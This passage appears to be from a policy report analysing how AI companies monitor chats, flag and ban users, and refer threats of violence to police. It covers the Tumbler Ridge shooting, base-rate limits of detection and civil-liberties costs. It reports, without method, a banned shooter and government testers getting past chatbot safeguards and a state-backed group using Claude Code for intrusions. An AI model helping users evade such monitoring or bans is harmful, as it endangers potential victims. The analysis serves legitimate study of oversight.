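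When a system flags an account, trained staff read the conversation and any relevant earlier activity. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for closer review. A banned user can appeal. OpenAI may also ban the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) describes milder steps that the company announced in October 2026. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times.

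OpenAI investigates a small share of cases more deeply. Staff rate the risk against a set of criteria and consult mental health and behavioural experts about difficult cases. If they find "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others," OpenAI makes a referral, meaning it reports the user to the police without being asked. Its public description of this process does not include the criteria. According to Mint's *Think twice before typing!*, OpenAI said in 2025 that it did not refer users who threatened only themselves, out of respect for their privacy.

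Anthropic appears to work in a similar way. A Florida arrest report describes automated monitoring for threatening content, followed by human review of the more severe cases, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*. Anthropic's published standards are less specific than OpenAI's. Its privacy policy allows disclosure when the company believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to a person or property. Its report on government requests uses a narrower standard for emergency disclosures, danger of death or serious physical injury. Neither document gives a threshold for when Anthropic will contact the police on its own initiative.

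The police hear about a dangerous user only if every stage of this process passes the case on, so extra stages can only reduce the number of real threats reported, unlike the extra layers in Lohn's models, which help the defender. Suppose 100 users are planning violence. If the classifiers flag 90 of them, the reviewers escalate 80% of those, and the investigators refer half of the cases they receive, the police hear about 36. Companies accept such losses because the later stages also remove false alarms, which far outnumber real threats.

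### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and brother at home. She then killed five pupils and a staff member at the local secondary school, injured many others, and took her own life.

OpenAI banned the shooter from ChatGPT in June 2025, eight months before the shooting. The public learned this from news reports eleven days after the attack. In a letter to the Canadian government on 26 February, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers had then considered both whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. According to the letter, OpenAI made no referral because, from what it could see at the time, it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

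The shooter had a second account. O'Leary says OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who returned, but the company discovered this account only after her name became public, and then gave the account to the police. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026), which draws on material from her chat history, reports that she moved to the second account soon after the ban. Over the following months, she repeatedly discussed weapons and mass shootings with ChatGPT and got past its safeguards.

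Lawyers for the victims' families reject OpenAI's explanation of the second failure, which is that its system missed the shooter's new account. In an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, they claim that OpenAI had no working safeguard against banned users opening new accounts, and that she followed the company's own instructions for doing so. In either case, she kept using OpenAI's product for about eight months after the company had judged her too dangerous to keep as a customer.

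### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary writes that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if the company discovered it today. The main reason is that OpenAI has changed what it counts as evidence. Mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts helped it refine its criteria, which now recognise that a user may be dangerous without having discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Instead of looking for imminent planning, as it did in June 2025, OpenAI now looks for imminent risk, which reviewers can infer from a wider range of signs.

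The change should help the referral stage catch more dangerous users, but it should also produce more false positives, because a teenager who writes violent fiction and one who is preparing to kill may both leave out the date and place.

Outsiders have no good way to check OpenAI's judgement that it would now refer the account. The people making that judgement know that the user killed eight people, a fact their colleagues didn't have in June 2025. British Columbia's attorney general says that OpenAI refused to let provincial officials see the conversations, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*. In a fairer test, reviewers who had never heard of the case would apply the new criteria to the June 2025 conversations, mixed with those of users who turned out to be harmless and with all names removed.

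O'Leary says that work on the new criteria began several months before her letter, so it may have started before the shooting. She does not say whether OpenAI applied the new criteria to accounts it had already banned. If it did not, the more sensitive threshold helps only with people who come to the company's attention after the change.

### Failure to notice and failure to act

OpenAI noticed the first account but did not call the police, and it did not notice the second account. These failures need different remedies. The existing classifier had already flagged the first account, so a better one would have made no difference. Lowering the threshold for referral would not have helped with the second, because no reviewer was looking at it.

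Judged by timing, the detection of the first account was a success. The warning came about eight months before the attack, whereas network defenders get hours or days, but no police response followed.

The ban may also have made the later failure more likely, because it removed the account OpenAI knew about and so the company's view of what she did next. Banning a user makes sense as a way to stop misuse of the product, but if the aim is to prevent an attack, a ban without a referral can leave everyone knowing less than before, unless the company reliably recognises the person when they return. Recognising her would also have helped because returning after a ban to discuss the same subject is itself a warning sign.

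OpenAI's staff disagreed about when to refer users to law enforcement. According to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, *The Wall Street Journal* described a summer 2025 meeting where employees from several departments reviewed about ten cases to settle the criteria. Investigators wanted to refer many more than the 15 to 30 cases the company typically referred each year. The legal team argued for more privacy, and the company pointed to the distress an unannounced police visit can cause a young person and their family.

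Two of the cases involved possible school shootings. OpenAI reported a student in Tennessee who appeared to be planning one. It decided not to report a teenager in Texas who had role-played an attack on his school for hours at a time and uploaded a photograph of himself with a gun. Employees know of no violence by the Texas teenager since then. This doesn't show that the decision was right, because even a one-in-ten chance of an attack would justify calling the police, and at those odds an attack would probably not happen.

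Lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting allege a similar split over the shooter's account. The plaintiffs say an internal safety team recommended a referral and company leaders vetoed it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). British Columbia's complaint alleges that reviewers saw a credible risk and that leaders applied a "higher threshold," as Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports. No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI's chief strategy officer denies that the people who made such decisions neglected safety, and says the executive whom the suits hold responsible had no part in this one. If the allegations are true, the software and the first human reviewers identified the risk, and the failure was in the leaders' decision not to refer the case.

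Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. British Columbia claims that one phone call could have prevented it. The police might have found weapons, or arranged psychiatric care for someone who had already been hospitalized for it. Or they might have found nothing they could act on, since most of the conversations about building weapons that Mother Jones describes came later.

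Warning signs also appeared outside OpenAI's service. In October 2026, the FBI arrested a person in Washington state for allegedly conspiring with the shooter. The federal complaint alleges that the two talked every day about weapons and possible targets on Discord, a messaging platform. The defendant has pleaded not guilty. A company that sees only what happens on its own service may reasonably judge a user's conversations ambiguous, even if they would be alarming when combined with conversations on another service.

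Failures to notice dangerous users are harder to study than failures to act, because they usually leave no internal record. Testers who pose as dangerous users can help find them. The US Government Accountability Office ran a similar test in 2026. Its investigators got four popular chatbots to provide information for hypothetical attacks despite some initial refusals, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing ended. Four chatbots are too few to give a miss rate, and a tester may look less dangerous than a real attacker, who might return to the subject for months. Still, the companies had no way of knowing that these users were harmless, so the late suspension suggests that detection may be too slow to stop an attacker who moves quickly.

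### Later referrals

News reports describe several referrals and police cases since Tumbler Ridge. Tom's Hardware relays local reports of the first four cases below. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, describes the case in Brazil.

| Place and date | How the police found out | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Lee County, Florida, September 2026 | Anthropic reported a threat to shoot up the sheriff's office | Arrest and felony charge |
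| San Antonio, August 2026 | The FBI alerted local police to an Anthropic chat about shooting at a school | Arrest on a felony charge |
| San Francisco, August 2026 | Anthropic reported a threat against its chief executive | No arrest or charge |
| Florida, March 2026 | OpenAI told the FBI about a user who spoke of killing an ex-girlfriend | Guilty plea and eight years' probation |
| Espírito Santo, Brazil, 2026 | OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry, about an alleged plan to kill a child and attack police | 54 days in custody, then release with an electronic tag; the man denies guilt |

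These cases show that the process can lead from a conversation to an arrest, sometimes within days, but not that it stopped an attack. The woman in Lee County described her conversation with Claude as a "diary," while police say that a message the next day mentioned a new gun. Prosecutors charged her under a Florida law that covers written threats that another person may view, so a conviction would establish that she made a threat, but not whether she would have carried it out. The guilty plea was also for written threats and leaves the same question open.

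The lack of a charge doesn't make the San Francisco referral a false positive either. The user claimed to have bought a rifle, and a police visit may be enough to change someone's mind. The list is also skewed toward arrests, because they create public records that reporters can find, while a referral that ends with a doorstep conversation usually does not.

A lawsuit in San Francisco alleges a failure after detection. The plaintiff, suing as Jane Doe, says ChatGPT encouraged the delusions of a former partner who was stalking her. According to IBTimes UK's *Woman Says ChatGPT Helped Her 'Mentally Unstable' Stalker Find Her*, she alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged his account over "mass casualty weapons" and that the company suspended it, then restored his access after a human review. She reported him to OpenAI in November 2025. The company called her report extremely serious but, she says,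 did not follow up. In January 2026 police arrested him on charges that included making bomb threats. OpenAI has since suspended his accounts and said it was reviewing her filing.

If this is accurate, the automated system was right and the human reviewer overruled it. Human review, which companies usually present as a safeguard against software mistakes, can also dismiss a correct alarm. OpenAI also had evidence beyond the chats. Doe (2026) says in a sworn statement, *Declaration of Jane Doe*, that the man copied her on emails to OpenAI that contained his conversations. Reports from people who know the user could be especially valuable, because these people know things about the user's life that a reviewer cannot see in a transcript. A company would still have to check such reports, because they can be malicious.

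### Two hundred referrals

OpenAI says it made over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. If it typically made 15 to 30 a year before, as the *Journal* reported, the yearly rate is now roughly 27 to 53 times higher. OpenAI may have become more willing to act, it may be noticing more threats, or it may have more threatening users, but the total alone isn't enough to tell which.

Rijo points out that OpenAI did not say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many users and conversations the referrals came from, how many concerned threats to particular people, or how many led to arrests or charges. OpenAI claims the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. In support, it links to news reports of two cases, the one in Brazil and a cyberstalking case in Florida.

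Even with all that information, the figure would leave out the people OpenAI missed. According to Novinky.cz's *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých* (2026), Tech Against Terrorism, which studies how extremists use the internet, has counted more than 30 publicly known cases in which it says people used AI to prepare or carry out violence, with over 70 deaths. If AI companies disclosed which of these people they had flagged beforehand, the list could give a first rough estimate of the share they missed. OpenAI has promised regular safety reports from early 2027, but has not committed to including such figures.

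OpenAI reports far more people for child sexual abuse material than it refers to police for violence. Its *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026 to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports. That is about 63,000 a quarter, roughly 300 times the number of police referrals for violence.

The difference is mostly in what the company has to establish. Possessing or sharing an image of child abuse is a crime in itself, so a reviewer only needs to recognise the image. Software can often do this by matching the image with a known one, and US law requires the company to report what it finds. A conversation about a shooting is usually legal, so a reviewer has to work out whether the person intends to carry one out, which can't be done by matching the conversation with known ones. The success of automated reporting for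 child abuse material is therefore weak evidence that the same methods could find people who intend violence.

The 126,597 figure does not measure sensitivity either, since nobody knows how much material OpenAI missed. The same page lists 28 emergency requests from governments to OpenAI over the six months, but these do not show how often OpenAI approached the authorities.

### Organised groups

Companies seem to detect organised groups more easily than lone attackers. A criminal gang or an intelligence service tends to use several accounts, return to the same task, and ask for things that reveal its purpose, such as working malware. By October 2025, OpenAI had disrupted over 40 networks that broke its rules, including scammers, hackers and covert political campaigns, according to BGR's *OpenAI Monitors ChatGPT Chats To Keep Everyone Safe*. OpenAI said it looks for patterns of behaviour because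 a single request to translate a text or change some code may be innocent.

The best-known case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Anthropic said it noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming tool, in mid-September and was highly confident that the users were a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group directed Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in for only a few important decisions. Some of the passwords Claude reported obtaining did not work, which hindered the attackers.

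Anthropic spent the next ten days investigating the scale of the operation, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying the organisations affected. This was too late for the victims whose networks the group had already entered. But Anthropic could see instructions aimed at all the targets, whereas each target could see only its own network. A single company's logs provided the kind of sharing between surfaces that is beneficial in Bono's model.

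Anthropic is the main source for this account, and some outside security researchers complained that it had published too few technical details for them to check the claims or look for the same intruders elsewhere. The case is good evidence that a developer can detect a large campaign on its own service, but it does little to establish how many campaigns go undetected. A patient group that spread its work over many accounts and several companies' models would be much harder to find.

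Organised users can also reveal more than they intend. In February 2026, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the same user had asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on a much wider set of covert operations, from which OpenAI inferred a large and sustained effort to suppress dissent. If OpenAI had banned the user after the first suspicious request, it might have learned much less. An investigator who wants to understand a network therefore has a reason to wait, but waiting gives the network more time to do harm.

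### Users whom no company can see

Detection depends on the dangerous person using a service that somebody monitors. When someone runs an open-weight model offline, its developer can't scan their conversations, ban them or report them. Some people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which could in principle monitor them, but they can switch to another host or to their own hardware.

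How much capability an attacker loses by switching to an open-weight model depends on how far those models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that they trail the best closed models by about four months. On cyber tasks, AISI puts the gap at four to seven months. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, then the best closed models can complete cyber tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as open-weight models can. That difference may keep a group that urgently wants the newest capability from switching, but a group that can wait half a year loses little.

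During the critical period that Pilz and colleagues describe, the developer of a closed model can also monitor who tries to misuse a new capability. After four to seven months, the same help may be available without monitoring. AI companies' monitoring therefore works best on the newest capabilities, and for a limited period.

The lag in open-weight models hardly matters to someone planning a shooting, because an older one could discuss violence for months just as well as a new closed model. Such people probably stay on monitored services out of habit and convenience, since the popular ones are free or cheap and need no technical skill. The Tumbler Ridge shooter went back to ChatGPT after she was banned. The Chinese espionage group also chose a monitored service, although it had the skill to run its own model. But these examples come from the companies' own records, which cannot include people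 who chose an unmonitored model. Publicity about arrests may also lead more careful users to leave monitored services.

In the earlier example, the police heard about 36 of 100 users who were planning violence. If 30 of the 100 used models that nobody monitored, and the process worked equally well on the rest, that number would fall to about 25. Even a perfect classifier and perfect reviewers could not raise it above 70.

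## Can anyone pick out the few people who intend mass harm?

Even on a monitored service, someone has to tell the few dangerous users apart from everyone else. Because those users are so rare, even a very accurate detector raises mostly false alarms.

All the inputs in this example are assumptions. Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion users, and 1,000 of them are planning to hurt many people. A detector scans each user once, with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. It flags 900 of the dangerous users and about 1.2 million harmless ones, so its precision is about 0.075%. Reviewers then check every flagged account with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, and their mistakes are unrelated to the detector's.

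| | Dangerous users | Harmless users | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 1,000 | 1.2 billion | 0.00008% |
| After the detector | 900 | 1.2 million | 0.075% |
| After the review | 810 | 12,000 | 6% |
| After another review of the same quality | 729 | 120 | 86% |

Reviewing the flagged conversations is feasible. At ten minutes each, 1.2 million reviews would take 200,000 hours, or about 100 reviewers working for a year. But if the company referred everyone still flagged after one review, the police would have to look into about 12,800 people, of whom 12,000 had planned nothing. To reach 50% precision without human review, the detector would need a false positive rate of about one in 1.3 million.

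### Mistakes that every reviewer makes

The result in the last row of the table depends on each check making unrelated mistakes. Reviewers who read the same conversation will often misread it in the same way. Suppose a tenth of the detector's false alarms come from people whose messages look exactly like a real plan, such as a novelist working on a scene, a teenager showing off, or a man whose anger will pass by tomorrow. If the reviewers wrongly flag all 120,000 of these people and clear 99% of the other false alarms, about 131,000 harmless users remain flagged along with the 810 dangerous ones, and precision is 0.6% instead of 6%.

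Another review of the same text would hardly help, because it would flag the same 120,000 people. Errors shared between reviews keep innocent people under suspicion, just as shared errors let attackers through Lohn's layered defences. Rereading the text cannot correct these errors, but other evidence might, such as a recent gun purchase or a worried relative's account.

### The case against prediction

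After the attacks of 11 September 2001, some US officials hoped to find terrorists by searching large databases. Jonas, then an engineer at IBM, and Harper, then at the libertarian Cato Institute, argue in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006) that this would not work. They object to predictive data mining, in which software searches everyone's records for patterns that suggest terrorism, but support starting with a known suspect and tracing links to other people.

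Their main reason is that there are too few attackers to learn from. A bank can train a fraud detector on many thousands of known frauds a year, but they counted only one or two major terrorist incidents every few years, each planned and carried out differently. Flagging unusual behaviour is no substitute, because most unusual people are harmless and a terrorist can try to act normally. Even well-targeted junk mail typically gets a response from only a few percent of recipients, but retailers can tolerate that because a wasted letter costs about a dollar. A wasted investigation costs much more and takes time away from real leads.

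Jonas and Harper describe a retrospective attempt at prediction. After the 2001 attacks, the owner of the data company Seisint searched its records for people with characteristics he associated with terrorism, including ethnicity and religion. His list of the 1,200 people he considered the biggest threats included five of the 19 hijackers, a precision of about 0.4% and a sensitivity of about 26%.

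This ranking looks impressive, since hijackers were about 66,000 times as common on the list as in a population of 300 million. But he made the list when everyone already knew who the attackers were and how they had operated, so it is weak evidence that he could have found them beforehand. The list would also have been useless against an attacker with a different background.

Ordinary police work might have done better. The CIA already knew that two of the September 11 hijackers had links to al-Qaeda, and both were living in the United States under their real names. One was in the San Diego phone book. The FBI assigned a single agent to find the other. That agent had never handled a counterterrorism lead and had 30 days to open a case. Jonas and Harper think a private investigator could have found both men by searching public records.

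The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) concludes that no known method can identify terrorists automatically. It emphasises the lack of "ground truth," meaning reliable knowledge of which people in a database are terrorists. Without this, nobody can properly train a detector or measure its mistakes. The report finds that the evidence for reading mental states from behaviour or physical signs is strongest for simple emotions, weak for deception, and nonexistent for terrorist intent.

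The council was less dismissive of pattern searches than Jonas and Harper. It thought searching for patterns known from earlier plots could be useful, partly because this might force terrorists to abandon proven methods for untested ones. But it said analysts should use a match only to guide further investigation, never as the sole basis for an arrest or a search. Taipale (2007) went further in testimony to the US Senate, arguing that counterterrorism needed predictive tools and that good design could reconcile them with privacy.

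### What attackers tell other people

These arguments are mostly about records of purchases, travel and phone calls, which reveal little about people's motives. But many attackers tell someone what they intend to do. Specialists call this leakage, which *Assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism* defines as communicating to a third party an intent to harm a target.

*Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014) studied 119 lone-actor terrorists, including some who only planned an attack. It found no uniform profile, but other people generally knew something beforehand. *An exploratory analysis of leakage warning behavior in lone-actor terrorists* (Rose and Morrison, 2021) reports that family and friends knew of the person's specific intent in 64% of cases, and that someone knew details of the preparations in 58%. *What Do Closed Source Data Tell Us About Lone Actor Terrorist Behavior?*,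 which used non-public data on British cases, found that the vast majority of lone actors had shown signs of a grievance, growing intent, increasing capability and attack planning before they attacked or were arrested.

The FBI found something similar among people who carried out public shootings. *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018) examined investigators' files on 63 attacks in the United States between 2000 and 2013. It left out impulsive attacks and those with little documentation, so the sample may make warning signs look more common than they are. Of the shooters, 56% had revealed their intent beforehand, including seven of the eight who were under 18. On average, each shooter had shown four to five kinds of behaviour that worried someone.

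There was often time to act. Among the 34 shooters whose planning time the researchers could establish, 77% had planned for at least a week. But people who noticed something worrying often spoke only to the future shooter (83% of cases had at least one such conversation) or did nothing (54%). Someone told the police in 41% of cases.

The FBI study includes only attacks that happened, so its 41% figure doesn't measure how often police stop the people reported to them. Suppose 100 people plan shootings, someone reports 65 of them, and the police stop 40 of those. Of the 60 who go on to attack, 25 had been reported, which is about 42%. In this example the police stop most of the planners they hear about, but the FBI's figure could also occur if they stopped very few.

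Leakage doesn't always happen where a company could see it. Rose and Morrison studied 31 people in the United States who planned, carried out or helped with attacks inspired by the Islamic State group, without taking orders from it. They tended to express general support for the group in writing and online, but were more likely to reveal their intent and plans in conversation with people they thought were sympathisers. Some attackers reveal almost nothing in time for anyone to stop them. The gunman who attacked a Pittsburgh synagogue in 2018 had posted many hostile messages online, but *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack* found only one that disclosed his intent, posted about a minute before the attack.

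### Why common warning signs predict so little

Leakage is common among attackers, but that does not make people who leak likely to attack. The likelihood also depends on how many harmless people say similar things, which studies of attackers alone cannot measure.

*The Base Rate Study* (Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) surveyed people in the UK, the United States and Western Europe about warning signs that researchers had found among lone-actor terrorists. Of the 706 people asked the most sensitive questions directly, 12.8% said they had expressed a desire to hurt others, 10.9% said they had interacted with extremists online, and 7.1% said they had searched for extremist material. The respondents came from a paid online panel, so they may not be typical, and some may have hidden embarrassing answers. The researchers also tried an indirect method designed to encourage honesty, but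 it produced impossible negative percentages for most of the sensitive items.

The two sets of results allow a rough calculation. If 64% of attackers reveal their intent and 12.8% of ordinary people express a desire to hurt others, this warning sign is five times as common among attackers. In the chatbot example, where one user in 1.2 million is dangerous, it would raise the chance that a particular user is dangerous to one in 240,000. Even five unrelated signs of the same strength would raise it only to about one in 400. In practice, warning signs tend to occur together, so an investigator would learn less from five of them than this calculation assumes. However, expressing a desire to hurt someone is much vaguer than disclosing a planned attack, and a specific disclosure should count for more because it is rarer among harmless people.

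Clemmow and colleagues found differences between lone-actor terrorists and the general sample. For example, the terrorists were more likely to have criminal convictions, low self-control and a diagnosed mental disorder. But the general sample reported more of some stresses, including money problems and bereavement. No single factor predicted violent extremism.

Rose and Morrison describe a study that set a harder test by comparing school shooters with other students who had already caused concern. Five warning behaviours, including fixation on a person or cause and identification with earlier attackers, were significantly more common among the shooters, but leakage was not among them. Leakage may therefore be more useful for noticing someone than for judging whether that person is more dangerous than others who say similar things.

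Professionals use an 18-indicator checklist called TRAP-18 to assess people who may become lone-actor terrorists. In a study of 111 lone actors cited by Rose and Morrison, 70% had at least half of the indicators. This figure is a form of sensitivity, but it can't be used to estimate false positives because everyone in the sample was a lone actor. Silver and colleagues say no single warning sign, checklist or algorithm identifies a future shooter.

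### How foiled plots came to light

*The Plots that Failed* (Dahl, 2011) collects 176 plots against American targets that were thwarted or failed for other reasons. Dahl notes that unsuccessful attacks usually receive much less attention than successful ones. Studies of successful attacks can give the impression that detection never works.

*Building on Clues* (Strom, Hollywood and colleagues, 2010) examined how US plots came to light between 1999 and 2009. It counted 86 publicly known cases, 68 of them foiled plots, according to the news site ExecutiveGov. Law enforcement or the general public supplied about 80% of the clues that led to plots being foiled. In most of the foiled plots, the initial clue was a tip from the public or an informant, or something police found during an apparently routine criminal investigation.

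A tip is valuable partly because it raises the base rate. Suppose one in 1,000 of the people whom relatives report is planning an attack. With the same error rates, the detector from the chatbot example would have a precision of about 47% among them, compared with 0.075% among all users. This gain in precision is also the strongest argument for starting with suspects, as Jonas and Harper recommend.

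The record of foiled plots is also biased, because it omits plots that the plotters abandoned and nobody detected. Some of the people police stopped might never have managed an attack on their own. Rose and Morrison removed three cases from their sample because undercover FBI agents had led the suspects to believe they were talking to Islamic State officials.

Evidence from mass data collection is less encouraging. For years, the US National Security Agency collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviewed the results, using classified material as well as public records, in its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014). According to extracts in beSpacific's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Issues Report on NSA Massive Metadata*, the board could not identify "a single instance" involving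 a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. The board recommended ending the programme, though two of its five members wrote dissents, which FreeGovInfo lists.

Analysts searched the records starting from phone numbers they already suspected, so this was not a test of predictive data mining. It does show that collecting everyone's records may add little even when investigators start with a suspect. An analysis submitted to the Senate Judiciary Committee found the government's two main examples of the phone programme's value unconvincing, but said there was little question that a separate programme for collecting internet communications was effective.

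### What language models change

Language models weaken the argument that there are too few attackers to learn from. A model can apply written criteria to what someone has written and consider the context, such as whether a threat belongs to a short story, without having to discover what a terrorist's bank statements look like. Human reviewers can do this too, but they cannot do it for 1.2 billion people.

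People may also tell chatbots things they would once have told only a friend. In the FBI's cases, all from before 2014, people noticed worrying behaviour through something the shooter said aloud 95% of the time, and online only 16% of the time. If some of these conversations now happen with a chatbot, they leave text that a company can search. But they may also replace conversations with a friend who knew the person well and might have called for help.

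Research on leakage may not apply to chatbots. Someone who uses a chatbot as a diary may not expect anyone to read it, unlike someone who tells a friend about a plan. Private writing might show a person's intentions more accurately, or it might contain more passing fantasies.

A better model could reduce false alarms, but the base rate would be as much of a problem as before. If the detector's false positive rate fell from 0.1% to 0.01%, it would flag 120,000 harmless users instead of 1.2 million. An independent review with the same error rates as before would leave 810 dangerous users and 1,200 harmless ones, a precision of about 40%. But a better model would probably clear the easy cases first. If the remaining 120,000 were novelists, teenagers and angry men whose messages look exactly like a real plan, the review would clear none of them, and precision would still be below 1%.

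Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how accurately language models pick out people who later carry out attacks. A company can check how often its model's judgements match those of expert reviewers, but the experts do not know who will attack. As a minimum test for older data-mining tools, the National Research Council suggested adding the records of past attackers to a large database and seeing whether the software finds them. This test would also suit language models. Failing it would be strong evidence against a tool, but passing would be weaker evidence in its favour, because the next attacker may behave differently and the old cases may be in a language model's training data.

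OpenAI made about 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, far fewer than the 12,800 cases left after one review in the example. The company must be much more selective, or its detector must raise fewer alarms. If there were 1,000 dangerous users and all 200 referrals were correct, OpenAI would have reported a fifth of them. But the number of dangerous users and the number of correct referrals are both unknown, so the total doesn't show whether the company refers too many people or too few.

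### Ranking people for help and accusing them

Whether a precision of 6% is good enough depends on what happens to the people on the list. Clemmow and colleagues think statistical scores may be most useful for deciding which cases to look at first when there are too many to examine closely. They cite an argument that such scores are reasonably reliable for groups but not for individuals. An alternative is structured professional judgement, in which an assessor works through factors supported by research and then makes a judgement about the individual. The assessor can also consider things that make violence less likely, such as a family that disapproves of it.

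A ranking can be useful even when it is mostly wrong about who will attack. Nearly half of the 63 shooters the FBI studied had been suicidal before the attack, and they had faced an average of three to four serious stresses in the previous year. Many people a detector wrongly flags may have similar troubles, so offering them counselling could still do them good. But the help has to work. As at Tumbler Ridge, there was a warning well before the attack in Southport, England. The teenager who killed three girls at a dance class there had already been referred to government prevention programmes three times, according to *Pathological fixation on shared beliefs*.

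A simple rule shows how much the response matters. Contacting everyone on a list does more good than harm if

p × B > (1 − p) × H

where p is the list's precision, B is the average benefit of contacting a dangerous person, and H is the average harm of contacting a harmless one. With 810 dangerous users and 12,000 harmless ones, B must be at least 15 times H. With 131,000 harmless users, it must be more than 160 times H. A private offer of help could easily meet either standard if it sometimes prevented an attack. An unexpected visit by armed police does much more harm to an innocent person, though preventing a massacre is so valuable that even this might pass.

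The rule would therefore permit harsh treatment of many innocent people if the feared attack were terrible enough. An accusation has to meet a different standard, based on the evidence against one person. Jonas and Harper cite a US Supreme Court case in which a police officer stopped and searched men who had repeatedly walked past a shop and looked in the window. The court approved because their behaviour fitted the planning of a robbery and didn't fit any common innocent pattern. A high score from a detector fails that test if thousands of novelists and angry teenagers would score as high.

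## What does watching for malicious intent cost in civil liberties?

Monitoring most directly harms the people a detector flags by mistake, such as novelists and angry teenagers. In the chatbot example, reviewers read the conversations of about 1.2 million harmless people. Most of them would never find out, but the 12,000 whom the company then referred might face a police interview, a search or an arrest.

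### People flagged by mistake

Nobody appears to have measured what happens to people whom AI companies wrongly report for planning violence. The best evidence comes from similar systems, such as those that scan photographs for child abuse, though a photograph is much easier to judge than a conversation. The *New York Times* article *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (Hill, 2022) describes a father in San Francisco who photographed his sick son. Google's software classified the pictures as child abuse, and the company closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and found no crime, but the investigator could not reach him because his phone number and email address both depended on the closed account. Google refused to restore the account even after the police cleared him.

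In 2013, Chicago police began using a statistical ranking of the people most likely to be involved in gun violence. *Predictions Put into Practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) compared 426 people on the list with similar people who were not on it. Those on the list were no less likely to be shot, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The ranking may have correctly identified likely shooters, or officers with an unsolved shooting may have started with the names on the list. In either case, under the earlier rule for deciding whom to contact, the benefit B was close to zero and the harm H was not.

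Mistaken suspicion can ruin people who are never arrested. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused more than 20,000 families of childcare benefit fraud and ordered many of them to repay tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Software helped choose whom officials investigated, but it was only partly to blame, since officials also applied very harsh rules to small errors.

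### Why a diary entry differs from a threat

The woman in Lee County, Florida, who called her conversation with Claude a diary denied that she meant to attack anyone, according to RMF24's *Kobieta z Florydy usłyszała zarzuty po rozmowie z chatbotem*. Prosecutors charged her under a law that applies only if another person may view the threat, as Business Today explains.

US courts give three reasons for punishing threats even though the Constitution protects most speech: threats frighten people, disrupt lives, and may precede violence. A threatening letter to a sheriff causes fear and disruption whether or not the writer is serious, but a diary entry causes neither unless somebody passes it on. The only remaining reason to punish the diary's writer is that violence may follow, and predictions of this kind are usually wrong.

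The writer's state of mind also differs. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must show that a speaker at least consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would see the words as threatening. Someone who believes that nobody will read an entry has not disregarded that risk, though someone who knows from the company's privacy policy that entries may be read perhaps has.

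If a company's reviewer counts as "another person," a sentence typed to a chatbot could be a crime partly because the company monitors conversations. The same sentence would not be an offence if it were written in a paper notebook or typed to an open-weight model on the writer's own computer. As more users learn that companies read flagged conversations, fewer could claim that they expected privacy, and more diary entries would become punishable. The Lee County case could test this reading of the law.

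Criminal law normally applies only once someone has acted. An attempt requires a substantial step towards the crime, and a conspiracy requires an agreement with another person, which a chatbot presumably is not. One reason for requiring an act is that people imagine far more violence than they commit. In the survey by Clemmow and colleagues, about one in eight people said they had expressed a desire to hurt others. The drawback is that the police may have to leave someone alone until he buys a gun. The alleged message about a new gun matters in the Lee County case because, if true, it moved the case from intent towards preparation.

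A private entry can justify a visit but not a criminal charge, as with the user who threatened Anthropic's chief executive. But where a law makes the entry itself a felony, prosecutors can easily bring a charge. A company that refers a troubled person to get them help can't control whether they get a criminal record instead.

### Lawful speech that people give up

A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful speech, reading or association because they think someone is watching. It is hard to measure because nobody records the questions people decided not to ask.

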